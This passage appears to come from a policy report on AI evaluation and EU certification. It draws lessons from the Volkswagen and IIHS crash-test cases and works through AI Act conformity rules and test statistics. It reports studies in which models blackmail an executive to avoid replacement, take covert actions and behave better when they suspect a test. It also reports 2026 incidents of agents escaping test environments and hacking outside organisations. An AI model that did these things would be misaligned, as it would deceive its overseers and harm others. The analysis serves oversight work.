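Volkswagen was an extreme case of a common problem. The European Commission's *Clean Mobility* reports that European diesels that passed the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre emitted 700 to 800 on average in real driving. A later ICCT analysis of diesels built before Europe required road tests found "suspicious" NOx levels in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages, depending on the group. The ICCT treats such levels as a sign that a car probably has a defeat device, which is weaker evidence than finding one in the code.

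The Commission had been working on a road test since 2007, eight years before the Volkswagen scandal, according to *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a brief by the Commission's scientists at the Joint Research Centre. The vote on the basic procedure took place in May 2015, according to DieselNet's reference page on the rules, *EU*, but that version only required carmakers to monitor and report emissions. The vote on binding limits came in October, a month after American regulators accused Volkswagen.

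The road limit is the laboratory limit multiplied by a "conformity factor", as ICCT (2016) explains. The factor was 2.1 for new models from September 2017, so a diesel could emit 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road. It fell to 1.43 in 2020 (114 milligrams) and to 1.1 in September 2023 (88 milligrams). The official reason for the tolerance was that portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory. By 2021, the Joint Research Centre estimated that a 23% margin would be enough, but the rules still allowed 43%. Parliament wanted to abolish the tolerance by September 2022, but member states objected that the instruments were not good enough.

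The road test worked, even with a generous tolerance. The Joint Research Centre tested about 90 cars designed under the new rules, and all of them met the road limits. Many older diesels had emitted up to several grams per kilometre. However, the tests stayed within the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that the regulation specifies. A road test covers far more of normal driving than a laboratory cycle does, but makers can still design cars to meet the limits only under the conditions it covers.

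### The side that nobody crashed

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American car insurers, rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. By 2012 nearly every model earned a good rating in its older frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width strikes a barrier. People were still dying in crashes that involved only a corner of the car, so IIHS added a "small overlap" test. In this test, 25% of the car's width, on the driver's side, strikes a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Such a narrow impact bypasses most of the structure that normally absorbs the force of a crash.

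Only about 10% of cars earned a good rating at first. Manufacturers responded quickly, and by 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 models. Nearly three-quarters of those then earned good ratings. IIHS engineers next took seven small sport utility vehicles with good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side instead. *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one would have earned a good rating on that side, while three would have been acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst, the Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and the door opened.

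Engineers could not reliably find the weakness by looking. The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had visibly different structures on the two sides, but the Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical and also did much worse on the passenger's side. Mueller and Nolan (2016), who reported these results in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, attribute the differences mainly to the structure giving way further on that side.

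IIHS also repeated the older 40% test on the passenger's side of two of the cars, including the RAV4, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, so a maker selling worldwide has to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it tested only one side. The comparison between the two tests is good evidence that the choice of test shaped the design, although two cars are a small sample.

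The makers had not deceived anyone. IIHS had encouraged them to improve the driver's side first if that meant fixing more models sooner. IIHS introduced a passenger-side rating in 2017. Its *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reported much better results, with inconsistent airbag protection the main remaining fault. By 2023 nearly every car IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

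### Raising the bar, and checking it against deaths

A rating that every car earns does not help buyers choose, so car testers make their tests harder, much as benchmark makers do. IIHS's revised side test uses a 4,200-pound barrier at 37 miles per hour, up from 3,300 pounds at 31, according to IIHS's *Few midsize cars excel in updated side crash test*. That raises the impact energy by about 80%. Euro NCAP, the European consumer crash-test programme, revises its requirements on a published schedule, most recently in 2023 and 2026, so makers know years ahead what they will have to achieve. It also attaches a year to each rating, so buyers can see which requirements a car met. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none when Euro NCAP tested it again in 2017.

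IIHS can also check its ratings against real-world outcomes, which few AI benchmark makers have done. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) compared driver deaths with the number of drivers in police-reported frontal crashes. Compared with drivers of poor-rated cars, drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die, drivers of acceptable cars 11%, and drivers of marginal cars 5%, though the 5% difference could be due to chance.

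The ratings therefore predict deaths, but only modestly, and they hardly distinguish good from acceptable. The true effect in the crashes the test imitates is probably larger, because American crash records do not identify small overlap crashes and the study had to include all frontal ones. However, some of the benefit may come from other improvements in newer cars, because the study's listed adjustments cover the driver, the type and weight of the car and the number of vehicles, but not the car's model year.

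The measurements behind a rating can be more informative than the rating. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* found that the risk of death was 30% lower when the pillar beside the driver moved 10 centimetres less into the cabin. Most of the measurements studied still tracked that risk, even though at least three-quarters of the cars were already within the "good" range.

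### Models that recognise a test

Most gaming of AI benchmarks resembles the crash-test case. A developer that tunes a model to a popular benchmark improves the scores buyers will see, usually without breaking any rules. Meta's entry of a special version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena was closer to what Volkswagen did, because voters judged a different product from the one users got. People at the company made a deliberate choice in both situations, but a language model may also behave differently in a test without anyone arranging it.

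Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one test and one real conversation at random, it would rank them correctly about 83% of the time. The human baseline was 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5.

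A model's ability to recognise a test matters to a certifier only if it changes how the model behaves. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed Claude Opus 4 in an invented company where it could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive, and asked it to consider whether the situation was real. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was a test.

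Something else in a run might affect both the statement and the behaviour, which could explain the difference. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also referred more often to being tested. When the researchers altered these references in its reasoning, it took fewer covert actions if the changes made it more aware of being tested, and more if they made it less aware. Part of the improvement may therefore occur only in tests.

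These rates come from 2025 models and do not carry over to current ones. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

If a model can tell tests from real use, a test can greatly understate how often it misbehaves. Take the two blackmail rates, which come from an extreme scenario: 6.5% when the model believes it is being tested and 55.1% when it believes the situation is real. Suppose that the model correctly identifies nine in ten situations, both in tests and in real use. A tester would then measure misbehaviour in 0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 55.1, or 11.4%, of runs, while the rate in real use would be 0.9 × 55.1 + 0.1 × 6.5, or 50.2%. If the model could only guess with even odds, both figures would be 30.8%. The test would be accurate as long as the model suspected a test equally often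 in both settings.

### Cheating without a cheat

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the conditions for switching modes and concealed them. A language model's behaviour comes from training, and its developer may neither want it to behave differently in tests nor know that it does. Once Contag and colleagues had the car's software, they could find the curves and match them to official tests. A language model is harder to inspect because it consists of billions of numerical settings that no engineer wrote individually, and an auditor cannot simply look up the rule it follows.

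The law on defeat devices is useful for AI because its definition does not depend on intent. It covers a device that makes emission controls less effective in conditions reasonably expected in normal use, with exceptions such as preventing accidents. Between 1991 and 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines ran on a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This addressed a stalling problem but also raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Official tests ran with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars. A rule for AI could similarly apply when a safeguard works less well in normal use than in testing. Intent would then affect the penalty, and a developer that looked for the difference and reported it would deserve different treatment from one that hid it.

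### Which remedies carry over

Unannounced tests work better against people who would prepare for them than against products that can detect them. After the Volkswagen case, American regulators added screening for defeat devices to their oversight, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Someone assessing an AI model can buy an ordinary account to check that customers get the model the developer submitted, much as an inspector can visit a factory without warning. The developer has no chance to prepare, but surprise does little if the content of the questions reveals to the model that they are a test.

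Testing under realistic conditions addresses that weakness, and the European road test is the best evidence that it can change a product. For AI, an assessor could build tests from real tasks and check whether people or models can distinguish them from ordinary use. Privacy makes this harder than measuring a car's emissions on the road. Some dangerous situations are also so rare that any test of them will look artificial. In those cases, a certificate should state how often the model appeared to recognise the test, because a good result means less if it did so in most runs.

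Rotating the criteria involves a compromise, because a wholly secret crash test would not encourage makers to build safer cars as an announced one does. But if IIHS had announced in 2012 that it would sometimes crash the passenger's side, makers would have had a reason to strengthen both sides from the start. AI assessors could likewise publish the hazard and the pass mark while varying the tasks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only checking those a company has selected, and to protect the criteria against gaming. Varying the tasks makes scores harder to compare, so assessors would need to repeat some tasks across models.

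Field data provide a check on all of these methods, but they arrived slowly in the car industry. The small overlap test began in 2012, and the study of deaths appeared in 2023. An AI model may be obsolete within months, but its use leaves records immediately. Brundage and colleagues propose continuous automated monitoring, with a fresh review after a major release or a serious incident. Access to the records is difficult because the developer or the business customer normally holds them, whereas anyone with portable equipment could measure a Volkswagen's emissions on a public road. Europe's new Euro 7 rules, which have applied to new types of cars since 29 November 2026, give users access to emissions data from monitors in the vehicle, according to the European Parliament. An AI buyer who wants similar access has to secure it in the contract, with terms on who may read the logs and how to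 protect the people whose conversations they contain.

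## Turning a legal duty into a test that can be passed or failed

Someone has to decide what counts as a pass before an assessor can make a test realistic or hard to game. Legislators seldom decide this themselves. They require "appropriate" accuracy or "acceptable" risk and leave others to turn those words into a number that a product must reach. Under the EU's AI Act, the company that makes the product usually sets that number.

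### From "appropriate accuracy" to a pass mark

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". High-risk systems include many used in education, law enforcement and public services, and AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as medical devices. National authorities cannot yet fine anyone for failing to meet the requirement. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines the requirement using the example of a tool that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles. The table uses invented figures to show how the legal phrase leads to the records that the maker of such a tool keeps.

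| Step | For the melanoma tool | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal term | "An appropriate level of accuracy" | The AI Act |
| Property | Finds the patients who need a dermatologist | The purpose the maker declares |
| Metric | Recall (share of melanomas found) and precision (share of alarms that are right) | A value choice about which errors matter |
| Threshold | Recall of at least 95%, precision of at least 5% | A value choice about how much harm is tolerable |
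| Test conditions | 10,000 patients from clinics that supplied no training data | Statistics, plus a value choice about which groups need their own results |
| Evidence kept | Each patient's result, the model version, and the reasons for the metric and threshold | Partly the Act's documentation rules |

In machine learning, "accuracy" means the share of predictions that are right. The European Commission has explained that the Act uses the word more broadly, for how well a system performs its intended task. A system can do well by the first definition and badly by the second, like the hiring tool that could score 90% by rejecting everyone. If 20 of the 10,000 patients have melanoma, a tool that clears every patient is 99.8% accurate, while one that finds 19 of the 20 but raises 300 false alarms is only 97% accurate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues quote the same 99.8% figure from the publicity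 for a skin cancer app.

Anyone who prefers the tool that finds cancer is judging how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. Suppose one missed melanoma is as bad as U false alarms. The errors of the tool that clears everybody are then as bad as 20U false alarms, and the other tool's errors are as bad as U + 300, so the other tool is better if U is more than about 16. Most people would probably accept that ratio for a deadly cancer, but no statistical test can establish it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some ethicists doubt a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service at all.

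A combined score hides this choice. The F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, is 0.11 out of 1 for the tool that finds 19 of the 20 cancers. A reader who saw only that score would not guess that the tool misses only one cancer. This is a good reason to report precision and recall separately, even though each then needs its own threshold.

The threshold also depends on the tool's role. A tool that replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist should do better than dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a family doctor may be useful with a weaker record. The same product could therefore pass for one use and fail for the other. Even if the maker sets the threshold by comparing the tool with people, it still has to choose between the average dermatologist and the best.

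A large trial can still measure recall imprecisely if few of its patients have the disease. In a trial of 10,000 patients, 20 of whom have melanoma, the recall figure depends only on those 20, and finding 19 of them is consistent with a true recall as low as 75%. Results for a smaller group, such as Black women, might depend on one case or none. A test set with the right share of women and the right share of Black patients can still contain too few Black women, so the maker has to decide in advance which combinations matter.

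European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to prescribe procedures and leave the value choices to providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market. This is probably unavoidable, since no single pass mark could suit every use, but it means auditors will often have to judge a company's reasons instead of checking a number.

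People disagree about such reasons. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), six people with legal training assessed 120 extracts from the technical files of invented AI systems. Three reviewers rated each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with one article of the Act. Their agreement was 0.651, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They disagreed most, on average, over the articles on data and on accuracy. One credit-scoring system got a 1 and two 5s for its risk management. Much of the disagreement came from one strict and one lenient reviewer, and agreement rises to 0.786 without them. Some of the six were students and the extracts were short, so experienced auditors with complete files might agree more often.

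### Eighteen requirements and a coloured gauge

COMPL-AI, developed by ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, translates the Act as a whole in a similar way. It derives 18 technical requirements from the Act and links 12 of them to public benchmarks. The 12 include privacy, fairness, toxicity and resistance to cyberattack. The other six include explainability and corrigibility (how readily people can correct a system), which have no agreed technical definition. COMPL-AI warns that it is not official auditing software for legal compliance. A model could score well on all 12 requirements and still fall short on the other six, and the pass marks for the 12 do not come from the Act.

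*VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery et al., 2026) describes a dashboard built on COMPL-AI for the French bank BNP Paribas. The bank's managers approve AI models, but engineers run the tests and bring a summary slide to the meeting. At one review, someone asked why a model had scored 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI. Staff had to search a 209-line log to find the ten answers behind the score. In the dashboard, a reviewer can click on a score to see the benchmarks behind it and a sample answer, and every exported document identifies the test run it came from.

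VERA also combines four requirements into a "Trust Factor" out of 100. Resistance to cyberattack counts for 35%, toxicity for 25%, and privacy and robustness for 20% each. The gauge turns green at 70, which none of the four small open-weight models reached, with scores between 58.9 and 67.0. If the bank had set the threshold at 65, three of them would have passed. Quériaux and colleagues say that the threshold is a policy choice and has no basis in the Act.

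Two of the four components gave every model the same score. Robustness was 1.000 because a simplified check had replaced the proper test, and privacy was 0.728 because the privacy test scans a set of synthetic documents, not the model. Together, these scores give every model 34.6 points. The dashboard marks the simplified check in its detailed view, but a manager who looks only at the gauge would not know about it.

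In a small trial, ten people answered questions about a test run, first from the raw files and then from the dashboard. Correct answers rose from 27 to 42 out of 60. Practice may explain part of the gain, and nine of the ten were AI researchers, not the compliance staff who are meant to use VERA. But only three people could tell from the dashboard how many benchmarks had been run, compared with seven from the raw files. That is worrying in a compliance tool, because an approver needs to notice what has not been tested.

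### What the Code of Practice requires

The accuracy requirement applies only to high-risk systems. The Act instead requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and limit "systemic risks". A Code of Practice published in 2025 sets out one way to comply. It is voluntary, and providers may show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

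Under the Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, every signatory must assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For each risk, the provider defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then explains how it uses the tiers, with a margin for error, to decide whether the risk is acceptable, so here too the provider sets its own pass mark.

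The Code is more specific about how to test. Providers must try to bring out everything a model can do, using at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse it would have, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. Before releasing a model, the provider normally sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report includes all relevant results, the scoring methods, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

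Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, and they must not depend on the provider financially or in any other way. A provider is excused from this requirement if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A provider can also skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that went through the full process or came out before the Code. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen and know of no change that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. These benchmarks can therefore help exempt a model from outside testing,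 even though they could never prove it safe. Saturation is a particular danger because a far more capable model could then score no higher than the old one. The Code does require up-to-date benchmarks and a wide safety margin, which should help if providers take both seriously.

After release, the provider must give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the same "similarly safe" exception applies. It may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days unless the case is exceptional. The Code does not specify how much access is enough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap and says that evaluators often get limited access and little time.

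### Do popular benchmarks cover the risks in the Code?

In Bench-2-CoP, Prandi and colleagues checked how much of the Code the best-known benchmarks cover. They listed 23 benchmarks from the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, selected five, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. Of the resulting 194,955 questions, 115,700 came from MMLU and 58,492 from BBQ, a test of social bias.

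Experts in AI safety, ethics and regulation labelled a sample of 597 questions by which of the Code's capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) each one tested. The researchers then compared three language models' labels with the experts' labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers used it to classify the whole collection.

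More than half of the questions (104,640) concerned a model's tendency to make things up. Bias accounted for 56,249 and unreliable performance for 36,258, with some questions counted more than once. Only 31 concerned cyberattacks, 17 CBRN weapons and 5 the ability to act autonomously. The categories with no questions were evading oversight, self-copying or self-improvement, automating AI research, and colluding or clashing with other AI systems.

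The researchers also grouped these categories under the Code's four main risks. By their count, 88.2% of the questions bore on harmful manipulation, 1.7% on CBRN weapons, 0.8% on cyberattacks and 0.4% on loss of control. The first figure overstates how much the questions test for manipulation. The Code does not link categories to risks, so the researchers made the links themselves, and they counted every question about bias or made-up answers under manipulation. Most of the questions about made-up answers came from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counted as made up. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

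The smallest counts are uncertain for another reason. A random sample of 597 questions would contain, on average, about 0.1 questions from the 31 on cyberattacks, so the experts' labels are almost no help in judging how well Gemini identifies such questions. Gemini may have missed some, although general knowledge exams are unlikely to test self-copying.

The choice of benchmarks is a more serious weakness. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, although coding skill matters for both cyberattacks and AI research. They also left out SecureBio, even though their own list shows that OpenAI and Anthropic use it. They acknowledge that developers commission confidential tests from specialists such as METR and Apollo, but argue that tests outside the public record cannot support public accountability. That is a fair point about openness, but the zeros still describe only six question sets,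 not everything developers test.

Other evaluations cover some of the missing risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists tests for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons that developers have reported, some of which allowed extra computing time or several attempts per question. The UK AI Security Institute has told models to escape from a simulated sandbox and measured how often they slipped past a monitor, which directly tests whether they can evade oversight. Prandi and colleagues' headline is therefore too broad, but they still show that a provider cannot demonstrate control of these risks by quoting its scores on popular exams.

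### How the AI Office has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to check providers' claims for itself. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

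In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office judged the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. Lawyers disagree on whether the Act covers the incidents.

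By late November the Commission had asked both companies further questions, including some about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. They also urge the Commission to go beyond information requests by running its own evaluations and, if necessary, using fines and removal from the market.

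### The rule of three

Even with a clear pass mark and a willing provider, some claims are very hard to test. Suppose a regulator required that a model give dangerous help in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a model at the limit should have no more than a 5% chance of passing. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A limit of 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one of those 30,000 trials fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total, with no second failure.

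Most AI tests are far smaller. The disclosure score at BNP Paribas was based on ten answers, and even ten perfect ones would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The Code lists large samples and statistical power among the signs of a sound evaluation but sets no numbers. Running 30,000 trials in its 20 business days would mean 1,500 a day. If an expert needed ten minutes to grade each trial, grading them all would take 5,000 hours. An automatic grader is quicker, but if it misses half of the failures, the tester needs twice as many trials.

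The trials must also be independent. If a tester writes 300 situations and rewords each one 100 times, a model that treats all the rewordings alike has in effect faced only 300 trials. Passing them would support a limit of 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000.

Such a test would also fail many good products. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000 is twice as safe as required, yet it would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a rate of about 1 in 285,000. Companies would therefore want to retest, but retesting would also let bad models pass. A model at the limit has a 5% chance of passing on one attempt and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten.

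For the harms that worry regulators most, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is still far too high. A service that handles a million conversations a day would fail 100 times a day at that rate. Showing that a system meets a limit of one in a million would take three million trials, and a significant change to the model could mean starting again.

Testing whether a model has a dangerous ability at all avoids part of this problem, which is a good argument for the Code's tiers of capability. Once a model has the ability, however, safety depends on how often its safeguards fail. Attackers also choose their prompts and keep trying, so a failure rate measured in ordinary use doesn't apply to them. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, someone who made 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A certifier can report how many trials a particular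 version passed and what kind of prompts it faced, but for rare harms there will seldom be enough trials to justify calling the model safe.

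## How European law certifies AI systems

A company will need to put a CE mark on a high-risk AI system before selling it in the European Union. The mark, also used on toys and electrical goods, is the maker's own statement that a product meets the law, and most high-risk AI needs no outside check. The AI Act requires an outside assessor for some biometric systems and for AI in products such as medical devices, but companies that sell hiring or credit-scoring software assess it themselves. The EU moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because the technical standards that providers need were late.

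### From classification to the CE mark

The seller of the hospital's hiring tool would first have to classify its product. The Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, and treats systems intended for them as high-risk. A provider can avoid the label if its system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, as a tool that ranks applicants does. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that a system's "intended purpose" depends on the provider's advertising as well as its instructions. So a seller can't avoid the label by calling its tool a filing aid in the manual if it advertises the tool as a way to find the best nurses. By June 2026 the Commission had published draft guidelines on classification, according to Arthur Cox's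 *EU AI Act* (2026).

The seller then compiles a technical file that describes the tool's purpose, design and training data, explains how people can oversee it, and includes signed and dated test reports. The seller also needs a quality management system, which means written procedures for design, testing, data and incident reports, with someone responsible for each.

The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks all this against the Act's requirements. For a hiring tool, the seller checks its own quality system and technical file, a procedure the Act calls "internal control". It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, this is a first-party declaration, not a certificate. A hospital that sees the mark knows that a company has taken legal responsibility for a claim of conformity, but not whether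 anyone else has examined the evidence.

After the sale, the provider must keep collecting and reviewing information about the tool's use to correct faults. It must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could count even if nobody was physically hurt. National market surveillance authorities can demand the technical file and order the provider to fix, withdraw or recall the system. If the provider assessed the product itself, an authority's inspection may be the first time an outsider sees the file, and the tool may already have screened thousands of people.

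### Which systems need a notified body

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider, if it fully applies the harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
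| AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices | The notified body that the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

The melanoma tool would usually belong in the last row, and the notified body that assesses it as a medical device would check the AI requirements at the same time. The hiring tool gets no such check, although it could wrongly reject far more people than the melanoma tool examines. According to the Act's preamble, this difference is suitable for an initial phase because professional certifiers have their experience in product safety. That is a reasonable argument for starting slowly, but self-assessment gives certifiers little chance to gain experience with hiring or credit software.

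When the Act's own procedure for outside assessment applies, the notified body audits the quality system and examines the technical file. It can ask for more evidence, run its own tests and, if other methods have not settled the matter, demand access to the model. Its certificate lasts up to four years for the uses listed in the Act and up to five for products. Developers keep changing their models, so the value of a four-year certificate depends heavily on what the law counts as a change.

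A "substantial modification" triggers a new conformity assessment. Osborne Clarke's text defines it as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For example, a provider that replaces the language model inside its hiring tool needs no new assessment if it planned and documented the replacement in the first one. Otherwise, it must check whether the new model affects compliance. It may well, since Gao and colleagues found that the direction of racial bias in hiring differed from one model to another.

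The definition gives providers a reason to plan their updates. A useful plan would state which tests a new model must pass before it replaces the old one, rather than just promise to "update the model regularly", which describes no particular change. However, a provider that assesses its own product also judges whether its plan was specific enough. Customers can also trigger the rule. A hospital that substantially modifies the tool, for example by retraining it for a new purpose, takes on the provider's duties.

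### Finding an assessor and paying for the work

To become a notified body, a testing firm applies to the authority its member state has put in charge of designation. The authority checks the firm's competence and independence and notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the firm is accredited and two months if it has proved its competence in another way. The Commission lists designated bodies in its public NANDO database, where a provider can check whether any covers its kind of system.

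National governments were slow to prepare for this. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, cites delays in national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason for acting. Many firms that could assess AI in medical devices already assess the devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that a firm seeking designation under both laws could make a single application and go through a single assessment. That would reduce paperwork, but firms would still need staff who understand machine learning.

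The cost to providers is uncertain. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), the Commission estimated extra compliance costs of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. A provider with ten such systems would pay roughly €240,000 to €400,000, less whatever it saved by sharing one quality system among them. These amounts would leave little money for extensive testing. At €50 an hour, the 5,000 hours of grading in the earlier example of a rare failure would alone cost €250,000.

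### How a standard stands in for the law

A provider may show compliance in any way that satisfies the authorities, but a harmonised standard makes this much easier. Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. According to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission requests a standard, and the standards bodies draft it, invite public comments and vote. The Commission then reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

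From that point, authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as the "presumption of conformity". An authority that suspects a fault can still investigate, but it has to show that the system falls short. A provider that ignores the standard has to demonstrate compliance from scratch. The European Commission's formal request for the AI standards limits the presumption to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", so a company that follows a standard on data quality is not presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements.

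Two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrical counterpart CENELEC, are writing the AI standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. They set it up in June 2021, and the Commission first requested standards in 2023. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. A year later the Commission was still worried about delays. It could have written its own "common specifications" as a substitute, but it told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead.

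Without standards, each provider of a high-risk system would have had to decide for itself what "appropriate accuracy" meant, at the risk that the authorities would disagree. Makers of biometric systems would all have needed a notified body as well, because they may assess themselves only if they apply harmonised standards. The national arrangements for designating notified bodies were also late.

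### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU published the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin. It gave those systems another 16 months and AI in regulated products another 12. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if some standards are still missing. The Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The delay therefore gives companies more time to release products that qualify for this exemption.

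The amendment also narrows the definition of "safety component", which the European Parliament and Council considered too broad. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product. Under the new definition, a component performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not perform a safety function, even inside a regulated product, but it can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone.

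For AI in products such as medical devices, the Commission may now set aside individual AI Act requirements where the law governing the product protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers. A maker of medical AI might therefore not learn until a year before its deadline which of the two laws it must follow on a given point.

Another change could make bias tests more accurate. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI, where the processing is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. A European hospital that meets the conditions could test its hiring tool for bias using the ethnicity applicants report, instead of guessing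 it as some companies in the ICO's audits did.

The amendment also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider that did not intend this use can still break the ban if the output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider's safeguards are inadequate. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. As with "appropriate accuracy", someone still has to decide what failure rate is low enough and how many attempts a tester should make.

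### The first standard and what it leaves untested

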